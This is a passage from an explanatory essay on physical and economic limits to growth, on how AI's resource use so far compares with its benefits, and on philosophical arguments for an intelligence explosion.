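But "for ever" requires g never to fall to zero. If g is 1% a year, each kilogram has to yield as much as a thousand kilograms did at the start after about 700 years, and as much as a million after 1,400. If g is 5%, the thousandfold gain has to come within 142 years. If there is a limit to what anyone can get out of a kilogram, faster invention only means that people reach it sooner.

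### Daly's cake

Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, a Romanian-born economist, was sure that there is such a limit. In *The Entropy Law and the Economic Process* (1971) he described the economy as a process that turns useful energy and matter into waste. Nobody can create energy (the first law of thermodynamics), and useful energy steadily degrades into heat too diffuse to do work (the second law), which is why nobody can burn the same lump of coal twice.

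In 1979, Georgescu-Roegen raised several objections to Solow's and Stiglitz's equations. One was that building more capital uses up more resources, so an economy that accumulated capital without limit would exhaust its mines. Couix finds this insufficient because new capital in the models already comes out of output that took resources to make. Georgescu-Roegen also said that capital and materials play different roles in production. Workers and machines transform materials, so adding more workers or machines can reduce waste but cannot replace the materials themselves. Third, he argued that even improvements in design must reach a limit. He thought anyone who denied this had to expect the economy to end in "an earthly Garden of Eden", as Couix quotes him.

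His former student Herman Daly, a founder of ecological economics, made the same complaint using a cake as an analogy. He wrote in 1997 that, in the Solow–Stiglitz models, "we could make our cake a thousand times bigger with no extra ingredients" by stirring faster and using bigger bowls and ovens. Output per unit of the resource can rise without limit in these models, even though a cake cannot weigh more than its ingredients.

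Wear and tear makes the objection stronger. Solow's model assumes that capital lasts for ever. If a fixed fraction wears out every year instead, with σ still at 1 and no technical progress, the economy cannot keep cutting its use of the resource towards zero. With few machines, it needs a lot of the resource to keep output up, and with many, it needs a lot for repairs. Any finite stock of the resource therefore runs out eventually, including the 15-year stock that lasted for ever in the example above.

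Solow and Stiglitz did not answer these criticisms for almost twenty years. *Ecological Economics* then asked them to respond to Daly's paper, which the journal's editorial described as "almost a direct challenge" to their ideas (Costanza, 1997, *Answering Georgescu-Roegen*). Solow replied that the entropy law had no immediate practical importance for modelling "a brief instant of time in a small corner of the universe". Daly answered that the law has everyday consequences, such as limits on the efficiency of engines.

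In a fuller reply, Stiglitz wrote that the models were meant for "the next 50–60 years" and that, although economists write them as if they ran to infinity, "no one takes these limits seriously" (Stiglitz, 1997, *Georgescu-Roegen versus Solow/Stiglitz*). Within that period, he argued, precise machines made from common materials can reduce the waste of rare ones. A drinks can contained far less aluminium than one from a few years before, and a calculator weighing a few ounces had replaced many pounds of calculating machinery. He also said that output means the value of services, and that nobody measures it by weight.

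The shorter horizon is reasonable for planning a national economy, but Stiglitz was changing the claim. In 1974 Solow had asked what consumption a society could maintain "for infinite time". In the singularity debate, a defence that holds for 50 or 60 years covers Ray Kurzweil's forecasts for the 2030s and 2040s, but it does not support Tesla's statement that "growth is infinite".

Stiglitz's point about services is the better reply, and Couix concludes that neither side proved its case because nobody had worked out how physical quantities relate to economic value. Lighting shows how both sides can be partly right. An old filament bulb gives about 15 lumens per watt and a good LED gives 150 or more. No source of white light can give much more than about 350, so after a tenfold gain, only about a twofold gain remains. However, the service people want may be reading in bed, which they can do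 on a lit screen without a lamp. Georgescu-Roegen was right about the limits on any fixed physical task, but he did not show a fixed limit to the value people can get from a kilogram or a watt.

Solow's examples of substitution included turning coal into liquid fuel to replace oil, and buying goods that need less material. Couix points out that neither example replaces a resource with capital, which is the only kind of substitution in the equation. The same is true of Kurzweil's hope of replacing rare elements with common ones, which swaps one resource for another, and of virtual goods, which change what people buy. An estimate of σ for a whole economy therefore cannot be used to determine whether zirconium can replace a particular rare earth, which chemists have to test for each use.

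### A bet on five metals

If resources are running short, their prices should tend to rise. In 1980 Simon invited the biologist Paul Ehrlich to bet on this. Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren, chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and put $200 on each. Simon would pay them the difference if the inflation-adjusted price of the basket rose over the next ten years, and they would pay him if it fell.

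All five metals became cheaper, even though the world's population grew by more than 800 million. Tin and tungsten fell by more than 60%, copper by around 20%, and nickel and chromium only slightly, according to Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025). In October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07. The basket had lost 36% of its real value, which was $360 in 1980 dollars and $576.07 in 1990 dollars.

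One decade is a poor test of a claim about the long run, and several researchers have rerun the bet with other starting dates. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, tried every ten-year period from 1900 to 2008. Gale Pooley and Marian Tupy did the same up to 2019, but measured prices by the hours a blue-collar worker had to work to buy the basket (HumanProgress, *Luck or insight*). Our World in Data looked at each metal separately, decade by decade.

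| Study | Measure | Who would have won |
|---|---|---|
| Kiel and colleagues | Inflation-adjusted price | Ehrlich, in 61.6% of periods |
| Our World in Data | Inflation-adjusted price, each metal separately | About half each |
| HumanProgress | Hours of work | Simon, in 54.2% of periods |
| HumanProgress, war years removed | Hours of work | Simon, in 69.9% of periods |

Simon was lucky in his decade, which Kiel and colleagues rank among the 15 worst for the basket's price. If the bet had ended in 1989, nickel and chromium would have cost more than at the start. But the rules favoured Ehrlich regardless of scarcity, because a price can rise by more than 100% but cannot fall by more than 100%. If one metal doubles in price and another halves, a basket with equal amounts of money in each costs 25% more and Ehrlich wins, although a single metal that doubled and then halved would return to its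 original price. Ehrlich would therefore make money on average if prices were volatile but had no trend.

Removing the war years helps Simon, but the justification for removing them is doubtful. The original contract was void only if the United States was at war on the day the bet ended. Wars also cause real shortages, which a forecast of abundance has to allow for.

Since 1900, the inflation-adjusted prices of the five metals have fluctuated around a fairly steady level, while yearly production rose 40-fold for copper and 250-fold for nickel. Kirchner (2025), in *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*, finds that a wider index of 42 commodities was lower in 2024 than in 1980, although the economist David Jacks, who built the index, sees a modest upward trend since 1950. Neither result fits Ehrlich's expectation that population growth would soon make materials much more expensive.

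These figures do not fit the promise of nearly free materials either. In most cases, ingenuity has done little more than keep up with demand. A blue-collar worker needed 87% less working time to buy the basket of five metals in 2019 than in 1900, but mainly because wages rose. Pooley and Tupy put the gain at 1.75% a year. At that rate, the working time needed to buy the metals would fall to a hundredth of its 1900 level sometime in the 2160s.

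Miners kept up with demand largely by learning to use poorer ore. In *Non-renewable resources, technological change and endogenous growth*, Stuermer and Schwerhoff (2019) distinguish reserves, which companies can mine profitably with present technology, from everything else in the Earth's crust. Innovation turns the rest into reserves, and there is so much of it that they treat it as infinite "for all practical purposes". This weakens the assumption that the stock of metals is small and fixed. However, using poorer ore means processing more rock and usually takes more energy. Producing a kilogram of copper takes at least 200 kilograms of ore at a grade of 0.5%, and about 17 tonnes of average crust. Metals, unlike fuels, can also be reused. If people recover 90% of a metal after each use, each kilogram is used ten times on average, and if they recover 99%, it is used a hundred times.

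Prices also don't reflect things that nobody owns or sells. Ehrlich would have preferred to bet on some environmental measure, according to *Remembering Paul Ehrlich*. In 1995 he and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider proposed a second bet on such measures, including the amount of fertile cropland per person, but Simon refused. In a passage quoted in Bet On It's *Truth Serum*, Pierre Desrochers, Vincent Geloso and Joanna Szurmak later scored that offer over its intended ten years and judged that Ehrlich and Schneider would have won on their own terms. Stiglitz had argued in his reply to Daly that markets economize on resources when they work well, but that with pollution they often don't work well. Inventors can profit from relieving a copper shortage, but they can profit from cleaning up a polluted river only if somebody makes the polluter pay.

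### Growing while using less

The drinks cans in Stiglitz's example became lighter, but people bought more of them. Researchers therefore distinguish relative decoupling, in which material use grows more slowly than the economy, from absolute decoupling, in which material use falls while the economy grows.

Worldwide, material use has grown more slowly than the economy, but it has still grown. The United Nations Environment Programme's *Global Resources Outlook 2024* estimates that people extracted 30 billion tonnes of materials in 1970 and would extract 107 billion in 2024. The world economy grew roughly fivefold in that time, so the material needed for each dollar of output fell by about 30%, or some 0.6% a year. With the economy growing at 3% a year, it would have had to fall five times as fast to keep total extraction constant. The report projects that extraction will rise by almost 60%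 between 2020 and 2060 if nothing changes.

Some rich countries appear to have cut their use of materials while their economies grew. In *More from Less* (2019), the management researcher Andrew McAfee showed that by 2015 Americans were using less steel, copper and aluminium than in the peak year for each metal. Such figures can mislead, because a country that imports a car does not count the ore and coal used abroad to make it. *The material footprint of nations* (2015), by Thomas Wiedmann and colleagues, corrected for this by tracing materials through world trade. Across countries, a 10% larger economy went with a footprint about 6% larger, and much of the apparent decoupling of growth from material use in rich countries disappeared. Helmut Haberl and colleagues reviewed 835 studies in 2020 and found that resource use and emissions often grew more slowly than the economy but rarely fell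 while it grew. Most of the clear cases of a fall concerned carbon emissions, which a country can cut by switching energy sources without using less energy.

Total weight is a crude measure of scarcity, since nearly half of the 107 billion tonnes is sand, gravel and similar minerals. The record also comes from a time when energy and materials were cheap and few governments tried to limit their use. It cannot show that absolute decoupling is impossible, but it is evidence against the idea that smarter production reduces material use by itself, because production became much smarter between 1970 and 2024 and the total more than tripled. People buy more goods when prices fall, and a singularity that made goods very cheap would have the same effect on a larger scale.

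### Waste heat

With enough energy, people could mine average rock, recycle almost everything and clean up most pollution, so the limits on energy matter most. Tom Murphy, a physicist at the University of California, San Diego, calculated how soon growth in energy use would reach those limits in a 2011 blog post called "Galactic-Scale Energy". He assumed growth of 2.3% a year because it multiplies energy use by ten every century, which makes the arithmetic easy. World energy use has grown by about 2% a year on average since 1970, so the assumption is not extreme.

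The limit comes from waste heat, which the Earth can lose only by radiating it into space. The rate of radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature. The planet absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over its whole surface and over day and night, and its average surface temperature is 288 kelvin, or 15 °C. If people add h watts per square metre, and the greenhouse effect stays as strong as it is today, the new temperature is about

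T = 288 × ((240 + h)/240)^¼

People now use about 2 × 10¹³ watts of power, or 0.04 watts per square metre of Earth's surface. The table shows what happens if power use grows tenfold each century.

| Years from now | Energy use, in watts | Heat added per square metre, in watts | Average temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 × 10¹³ | 0.04 | 15 °C |
| 100 | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 0.4 | 15.1 °C |
| 200 | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 4 | 16 °C |
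| 300 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 39 | 26 °C |
| 400 | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 390 | 94 °C |

After 400 years the surface is close to the boiling point of water. Fusion reactors or power beamed down from satellites would cause this warming just as coal would, because it doesn't come from carbon dioxide. The real temperatures would probably be higher, since warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat. Slower growth only delays the result. At 1% a year, the surface reaches the same temperature after about 925 years.

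Solar panels on the ground are a partial exception, because most of the sunlight they catch would have warmed the ground anyway. But they reach a different limit at almost the same time: after about 380 years, demand growing at 2.3% a year would exceed all the sunlight the Earth absorbs, even if panels covered every ocean and wasted nothing. A superintelligence could invent better panels and reactors, but it could not change how much heat a planet radiates at a given temperature. People could move heavy industry into space, where the limits Eric Drexler calculated would apply instead.

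Many economists reply that Murphy's limit applies to energy, while an economy is measured in value. People pay for songs, medical advice and good company, and these can become more valuable without using more energy, as Stiglitz said of services in general. If energy use stopped growing and the economy kept growing at 2% a year, each unit of energy would have to support about 2,750 times as much value after 400 years, which nobody has shown to be impossible.

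Murphy finds it implausible. In a later post, "Exponential Economist Meets Finite Physicist" (2012), he argued that if the economy grew for ever on a fixed supply of energy, spending on energy would shrink to a negligible part of income. Energy would then cost almost nothing, even though everybody needs it and nobody can increase the supply, and one rich person could buy all of it. That is a good objection to one kind of endless growth, but the price of energy could also rise along with incomes. In the Cobb–Douglas case, the resource keeps the same share of income for ever, however scarce it becomes. Energy would then stay expensive, and people would become richer only in things that take very little of it. Measured output could keep growing, but scarcity would remain, because people would still have to work as many hours as before to pay for a hot bath.

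The heat limit is also a long way off. A hundredfold rise in energy use would take 200 years at Murphy's rate and would warm the planet by a little over 1 °C in this calculation. That energy use would be twice the 10¹⁵ watts that Kurzweil cites as safe, and the warming would be serious, but the planet would be nowhere near boiling. Solar panels could avoid most of the heating, but they would have to cover about a third of the world's land, so lack of land would probably limit solar power on that scale before heat did.

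Ample energy for everyone would take much less than a hundredfold rise. The average American uses nearly 10,000 watts, counting industry and transport as well as the home. If ten billion people, roughly the population that the United Nations expects late this century, each used 10,000 watts, the total would be 10¹⁴ watts, or five times what the world uses now. The waste heat would raise the average temperature by about 0.06 °C. Solar panels that turn a fifth of the sunlight into electricity could supply this much power from about 2.6 million square kilometres, slightly less than the area of Argentina. So physics rules out endless growth in energy use on Earth, but everyone could use as much energy as Americans do today. If energy use grew 2.3% a year, the world would reach that level in about 70 years, and growth could then stop.

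## Has AI so far eased scarcity or added to it?

Physics allows everyone to use as much energy as Americans do now, so the practical question is how quickly people can build the supply. Researchers have applied AI to batteries, crops, power grids and fusion reactors, and it has been in wide use since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. That is long enough for a first comparison of what AI consumes with what it has helped to supply, and so far the consumption is much easier to find in the statistics.

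### Electricity

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (April 2026) by the International Energy Agency (IEA). That was about 1.7% of the 28,600 terawatt-hours used worldwide that year, a total given in the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*. The agency's *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 projects that data centres will use roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030 if governments keep to their stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

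Much of this electricity is not used for AI, because data centres also store files and stream films. But the centres built mainly for AI are growing fastest. Their consumption rose by 50% in 2025, and in April the IEA expected them to account for about half of the total by 2030.

Growth of about 100 terawatt-hours a year will not cause a worldwide shortage. Solar power alone should add more than 600 a year until 2030, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030*. The strain is local because data centres cluster together, and in some regions they already use 20–30% of the electricity. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, reports that the *Outlook* counts 93 large AI sites with a planned capacity of around 50 gigawatts, about as much as Great Britain needs at its peak.

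The *Outlook* also projects that data centres' carbon emissions will rise by 70% by 2030 (Kitson, 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). Emissions would rise because electricity use doubles in the same projection, even though each kilowatt-hour would produce almost a fifth less carbon.

### Has AI made electricity dearer?

Data centres had not raised electricity prices in most of the United States by 2024. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that the states where electricity demand grew fastest between 2019 and 2024 generally saw prices fall after inflation. In the fastest-growing states, prices fell by more than one cent per kilowatt-hour, according to slides by the laboratory and The Brattle Group. This correlation could be misleading, since companies may choose to build data centres where power is already cheap. The American Public Power Association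 reports that EPRI, a research institute funded largely by electricity companies, adjusted for the choice of location and still concluded that data centres had modestly lowered average prices between 2015 and 2024.

More demand for electricity can lower its price because much of the cost of a power system is fixed. For example, a system that sells 100 units and spends $50 on plants and wires and $50 on fuel and other running costs has an average cost of $1 a unit. A data centre then buys 20 more units. If the system has spare capacity, only the running costs rise, to $60, and the average cost falls to $110/120, or 92 cents. If the system also has to spend another $20 on plants and wires, the average rises to $130/120, or $1.08.

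The second case resembles what happened in PJM, the grid that serves 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, D.C. PJM holds auctions in which it pays power stations to be available in future years. The price rose from $29 per megawatt-day to $270 in a single auction and reached the legal maximum in the next two. PJM's independent market monitor recalculated the $270 auction without data centres and found that they added $9.3 billion to its cost. The IEA agrees that they were a key factor, but also points to delays in connecting new power stations and to changes in the auction's rules.

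Elsewhere the evidence is mixed. E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), a review by an energy consultancy, cites a Georgia Tech paper that found a small average rise in prices in a sample of counties after their first data centre opened. National retail prices rose 2.5% faster than inflation in 2025, and *Electricity prices outpace inflation as data centers proliferate* (Storrow, 2026) suggests that the year may mark a turning point. The figures for 2026 will be harder to interpret because war in the Middle East has made natural gas more expensive. Unlike the increase in PJM's capacity prices, a nationwide increase caused by AI is not well established.

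### Memory chips, water and copper

AI's clearest effect on scarcity so far is a shortage of computer memory. Prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, while manufacturers' stocks fell from almost four months' supply to about three weeks', according to the IEA. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which takes up three times as much factory capacity per gigabyte as ordinary memory. Phone and laptop makers compete with AI companies for the output of the same factories. A new factory takes about two years to start production, and the IEA expects the shortage to last until at least late 2027.

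Data centres' water use is a smaller problem than public debate suggests, except in some towns. Lawrence Berkeley researchers estimated in 2024 that American data centres had directly consumed about 66 billion litres in 2023, mostly evaporated for cooling. That is about 0.015% of the water Americans take from rivers, lakes and wells in a year, though the comparison understates data centres' share of the water consumed, because power stations return much of what they take. The power stations that supply the data centres consumed roughly 12 times as much. In The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, Google's data centres used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021, which could strain the supply in a dry year.

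There are only estimates of how much copper AI uses. The industry often quotes 27 tonnes per megawatt, a figure based on one Microsoft data centre near Chicago. The IEA expects companies to add around 20 gigawatts of AI servers a year by 2030, which at that rate would take 540,000 tonnes of copper a year, or about 2% of what the world now uses. Copper reached record prices in January 2026, but nobody has shown how much of the rise was due to AI. An accident had closed one of the world's largest mines, and traders were moving copper to the United States ahead of possible tariffs.

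### New materials and enzymes

The largest numbers on the benefit side come from the search for materials. GNoME, the Google system that Kurzweil cites, added 381,000 crystals to the list of compounds that calculations predict to be stable. Amil Merchant and colleagues, who built it, reported in 2023 that other laboratories had independently made 736 of its structures, about one for every 500 crystals the system added. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the predictions in 2024 and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful.

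Making the compounds has proved harder to automate than predicting them. In 2023 researchers at Berkeley reported that A-Lab, a robotic laboratory guided by AI, had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Josh Leeman and colleagues reanalysed the data and concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials, largely because it had mistaken known, disordered compounds for new, ordered ones. Microsoft's MatterGen, described in *Nature* in 2025, proposes crystals to fit a requested property. Its developers asked for a material with a stiffness of 200 gigapascals, made one of the candidates and measured 169. The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt then pointed out that the compound had been known since the 1970s and was in MatterGen's training data.

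A battery project has come closer to relieving a real shortage. Microsoft and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory screened 32 million candidates for a solid electrolyte, the part of a battery that carries ions between its two ends. They narrowed the list to 18, then made and tested one that could cut the lithium in a battery by about 70%. The AI predicted material properties 1,500 times faster than the standard calculation, according to the IEA, and a search that would normally take years took days. The researchers built a small working battery, but it is still far from a product that can last thousands of charges and compete on price.

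None of these papers describes a material in commercial production. In May 2025, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data behind a widely reported 2024 paper by one of its doctoral students, and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. The paper had claimed that scientists at a large company who used AI discovered 44% more materials, and that new products followed.

Enzyme design has made firmer progress. In 2025 Anna Lauko, Samuel Pellock and colleagues at the University of Washington used AI to design enzymes from scratch that split ester bonds, a type of chemical bond. The best had a catalytic efficiency of 2.2 × 10⁵ per molar per second, slightly above that of a typical natural enzyme. However, the test molecule splits easily, and industry needs enzymes for tougher ones. Earlier, a group at the University of Texas used machine learning to improve a natural enzyme that digests PET,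 the plastic in drinks bottles. The improved version broke down samples from 51 used containers almost completely within a week. Cheap enzymes of this kind would turn waste into raw material, as advocates of abundance hope, but the experiment used laboratory samples, and the world makes tens of millions of tonnes of PET a year.

### Fusion, grids and farms

A fusion reactor has to hold a gas of charged particles at over 100 million degrees, and the gas keeps escaping the magnetic field meant to confine it. In 2022 DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained an AI controller in simulation, then used it to run all 19 magnetic coils of an experimental reactor, where it held the gas in several different shapes. In 2024 a team led from Princeton used AI on a reactor in San Diego to predict one common instability up to 300 milliseconds ahead and avoid it. Both results solve real problems, but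 no fusion plant supplies electricity to a grid, so AI has not yet added to the energy supply through fusion.

Electricity companies already use AI every day. In the IEA's largest example, software adjusts heating and cooling in 250,000 buildings across eight European countries. It can cut demand by two gigawatts when the grid is under stress, which is as much as two large power stations produce, or about 1.3 kilowatts for each of the 1.5 million devices involved. In Chile, AI forecasts of wind power are up to 15% more accurate than the previous standard, so operators waste less of it. In the United States, AI tools monitor more than 10,000 transformers for signs of failure, and the company that sells the software says they significantly reduce outages. These are case studies without control groups, and the IEA notes that most successes so far have been individual projects.

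Weather forecasting offers the strongest evidence of a benefit from AI, because anyone can compare a forecast with the weather that followed. In 2024 Ilan Price and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that their model GenCast was more accurate than the leading conventional system on 97.2% of 1,320 combinations of weather variable, altitude and number of days ahead. The European forecasting centre that runs the conventional system began using its own AI model daily in February 2025, and reported gains of up to 20% on some measures and about a thousandfold reduction in energy use per forecast.

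Better forecasts can help farmers grow more food from the same land. In 2025 India's government sent AI-based predictions of the monsoon's arrival to about 38 million farmers. In an earlier randomized trial in 250 Indian villages, farmers who learned that the rains would come later than they had expected planted less land, while those who got good news spent more on seed and fertilizer. But the trial used an older forecasting method, and it remains unclear how much food the AI forecasts have added. Savings in farm chemicals are easier to measure. John Deere, which makes camera-guided sprayers, reported that farmers used them on about five million acres in 2025 and cut herbicide use by nearly half, because the machines spray weeds and skip bare soil.

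### How much energy could AI save?

The IEA estimates that if everyone adopted the AI applications that already work in industry, transport and buildings, they would save 13.5 exajoules (3,750 terawatt-hours) of energy in 2035. That is about as much as Indonesia uses in a year, and nearly four times the electricity the agency expects data centres to use in 2030. In an earlier report, from April 2025, the agency estimated that AI could cut the world's energy-related emissions by around 5% in 2035. Data centres would then emit about 350 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, or roughly 1% of the world's energy-related total.

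By these figures, AI could save far more energy than it uses. But 13.5 exajoules is an estimate of potential savings, and in 2025 the IEA warned that the actual effect could be "marginal" without new policies. Energy companies told the agency their greatest obstacle was a lack of staff with digital skills. In many countries, regulated electricity companies earn a fixed return on what they invest in equipment, which gives them a reason to prefer a new power line to cheaper software. Even without these obstacles, the saving would be 3% of the 450 exajoules the world's energy users consume.

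The comparison also groups together very different kinds of AI. The chatbots and agents that drive the growth in electricity demand are very large general-purpose models, while many of the programs that run heating systems or forecast wind power are small, specialized and cheap to train. The saving is therefore a poor argument for building the new data centres, since most of it could be achieved without most of them.

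### The rebound effect

In *The Coal Question* (1865) the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that better steam engines had not reduced Britain's use of coal. They made steam power cheaper, so people found many more uses for it. Economists call this the rebound effect, or the Jevons paradox when total use rises.

Suppose an AI task takes 10 watt-hours and people run it a million times a day, using 10 million watt-hours in total. If engineers cut the energy per task to one watt-hour and people then run it 20 million times a day, total daily use doubles to 20 million watt-hours.

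How much use rises depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in use for each 1% fall in price. The table assumes that a task's price and energy use both fall to a tenth of their original levels and that the elasticity stays constant.

| Price elasticity | Number of tasks | Total energy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as many | 0.32 times as much |
| 1 | 10 times as many | the same |
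| 1.3 | 20 times as many | 2 times as much |
| 1.5 | 32 times as many | 3.2 times as much |

A rebound this large is not inevitable. Refrigerators became far more efficient, but few households bought many more of them. Demand for AI, however, has so far grown by much more than enough to offset the efficiency gains. The IEA estimates that the energy used per task has fallen at least tenfold a year, yet AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025. If the mix of tasks had stayed the same, people would have had to run about 15 times as many of them, while the number of users only tripled.

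Heavier tasks probably explain much of the gap. In the IEA's estimates, a medium-sized model uses about 0.05 watt-hours to write a short text, but about 50 watt-hours to work as an agent that reasons through several steps. If one in a hundred short-text requests becomes an agent task, average energy per request rises elevenfold, enough to cancel a year's tenfold improvement in efficiency.

People run more tasks because they value the results, so the rebound is itself a kind of abundance. In the example, they get 20 times as much computing for twice the energy, but this does not leave more electricity for anyone else. Savings elsewhere can shrink in the same way, since AI that makes trucking cheaper will put more trucks on the road. AI may also make people richer, and richer people use more energy. The IEA estimates that this could raise world energy demand by 1–4% in 2035, about the size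 of the whole potential saving.

### Discovery is faster than building

AI has shortened some searches from years to days, but the equipment needed to use the results still takes years to arrive. The times below come from the IEA, with those for mines taken from a 2021 study.

| Project | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Data centre | 1–2 years |
| Memory-chip factory | about 2 years |
| Delivery of a large transformer | 2–3 years |
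| Delivery of a gas turbine | about 5 years |
| Grid connection, in many places | up to 5–10 years |
| Mine, from discovery to production | about 16 years |

More than 2,500 gigawatts of power plants, batteries and large users such as data centres are waiting for a grid connection worldwide, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. Many of the solar and battery projects in that queue use technology that already exists. The agency thinks that better use of existing lines and more flexible rules could connect up to 1,600 gigawatts fairly soon. AI can help make better use of the lines, but regulators have to change the rules, and neighbours can still object. In the second quarter of 2025, local opposition blocked or delayed 20 American data-centre projects worth $98 billion.

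A lack of money can also cause delays. The French company Carbios published a description of its own plastic-digesting enzyme in 2020 and planned a factory that would process 50,000 tonnes of PET a year. In December 2024 it postponed construction while it looked for more funding.

The advocates have a better case in mining. Exploration and feasibility studies, which are partly intellectual work, take more than 12 of the 16 years, and construction takes less than three. KoBold Metals, an American company that uses AI to decide where to drill, took over a known copper deposit at Mingomba in Zambia and found it exceptionally rich. It plans to produce about 300,000 tonnes of copper a year, more than half of what the 20 gigawatts of new AI servers would need annually. But it does not expect to start producing until the early 2030s, because it still has to sink deep shafts.

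Shortages also encourage people to build, as Julian Simon argued. Memory makers are rushing to open new factories. By the end of 2025, data-centre companies had agreements covering 45 gigawatts of small nuclear reactors, up from 25 a year earlier, although the first will not run until around 2030. By January 2026, large users in Texas had asked to connect over 230 gigawatts, nearly three times the state's record demand. Yet prices for electricity to be delivered there in 2030 were little higher than for 2027, so traders evidently expected many of the projects not to be built and supply to keep up with the rest.

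Someone who expects a singularity can fairly reply that none of this tests the main idea. The argument for ending scarcity depends on robots digging the mines and building the factories, but so far AI has mostly advised people who do that work at their usual speed. AI's use of resources doesn't settle the question either, because investment uses resources before it yields any. Railways consumed great quantities of iron before they carried much freight, and in their first few years they would have looked like a waste of it.

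The figures count against the simpler belief that more intelligence quickly makes everything more abundant. Between 2023 and 2026, AI went from making mistakes in school arithmetic to proving famous theorems, while waiting times for electrical transformers and turbines grew, partly because of AI companies' own orders. If machines begin to remove the bottlenecks in construction, those waiting times should shorten even as orders keep rising.

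## Does the argument for an intelligence explosion hold?

The machines that would remove those bottlenecks are supposed to come from an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do AI research and so build better AI researchers. Philosophers have argued about this loop since the 1960s, and economists have recently started trying to measure its strength.

### From Good to Bostrom

I. J. Good argued in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Such a machine could design better machines by definition, but an explosion does not follow, because each new machine might be a smaller improvement than the one before.

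Suppose people score 100 on an intelligence scale and build a machine that scores 110. If every machine builds a successor that is 10% better, the 25th machine scores more than 1,000. If instead each percentage gain is half the previous one (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on), every machine still builds a better one, but none reaches 122. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of Good and names diminishing returns and bottlenecks as two things that could prevent the explosion.

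The philosopher David Chalmers tried to close the gap in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). The argument has three premises.

1. Before long, people will build AI as intelligent as themselves.
2. Soon after that, there will be AI more intelligent than any human.
3. Soon after that, there will be superintelligence, at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

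"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise also depends on there being no obstacle, such as a catastrophe or a decision not to build such machines. Chalmers (2012) kept to this cautious conclusion in *The Singularity*, a reply to 26 commentaries.

The second premise depends on how people create the first human-level AI. If they can extend their method, for example by writing better programs, doing so will produce a more intelligent AI. Parents also create human-level intelligence, but they cannot easily improve the method. The third premise rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The example above assumes this thesis, so the gains stay at 10% instead of shrinking.

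Chalmers supports the thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person, arguing that a fairly small advantage in ability let Turing design a computer when the average person could design nothing of importance. Thorstad (2024) replies in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the example comes from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that gains stay proportional later. Thorstad adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may well have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design a computer, so intelligence and design ability are not the same thing.

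Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, put the argument into a formula in *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, recalcitrance is the effort needed for each unit of improvement, and I is the system's intelligence. The formula gives very different results under different assumptions.

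| Optimization power | Recalcitrance | Growth of I |
|---|---|---|
| constant | constant | the same amount every year |
| proportional to I | constant | exponential |
| proportional to I | proportional to 1/I | hyperbolic |

Bostrom derives an explosion from the last row, where the AI does more of the design work as it improves and each further unit of improvement becomes easier. To justify the second assumption, he supposes that a system's capacity doubles every 18 months under roughly constant effort, in line with Moore's law (the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years) and advances in software.

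Some of these premises are conceptual. Good's first step is true by definition, and so is Bostrom's formula, because recalcitrance means effort divided by improvement. Whether intelligence is a single quantity that could rise by 10% is also partly a conceptual question, though Thorstad grants that it is for the sake of argument. Whether the argument holds depends on three empirical premises: that people will build AI that can take over AI research, that the gains will stay large for many generations, and that nothing else the research needs will run short. Thorstad's five objections are mostly to these premises.

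### The burden of proof

Thorstad first objects that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18. By comparison, a quantity growing 2% a year takes almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. Fast growth today would not be enough evidence for such a model, because growth has to stay fast while intelligence rises by many orders of magnitude.

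Bostrom's specific reasons for expecting an explosion do not meet this standard. He suggests that engineers could quickly simplify the first computer emulation of a brain, train an AI on a whole library, or run it on more hardware. Thorstad accepts that such improvements are plausible but sees no reason to think they would continue long enough. Bostrom also suggests that one clever software insight might produce superintelligence. That is possible, but he gives no evidence for it.

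However, a more modest claim needs less evidence. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses "intelligence explosion" to mean an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, co-wrote the paper with researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, among others. Their version does not require a machine as far above people as people are above mice, so much of Thorstad's case for doubt applies to it less strongly. But evidence for this kind of explosion is weaker evidence for the larger one. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) points out that even if AI systems get better at improving AI for a few generations, this does not mean progress will keep accelerating.

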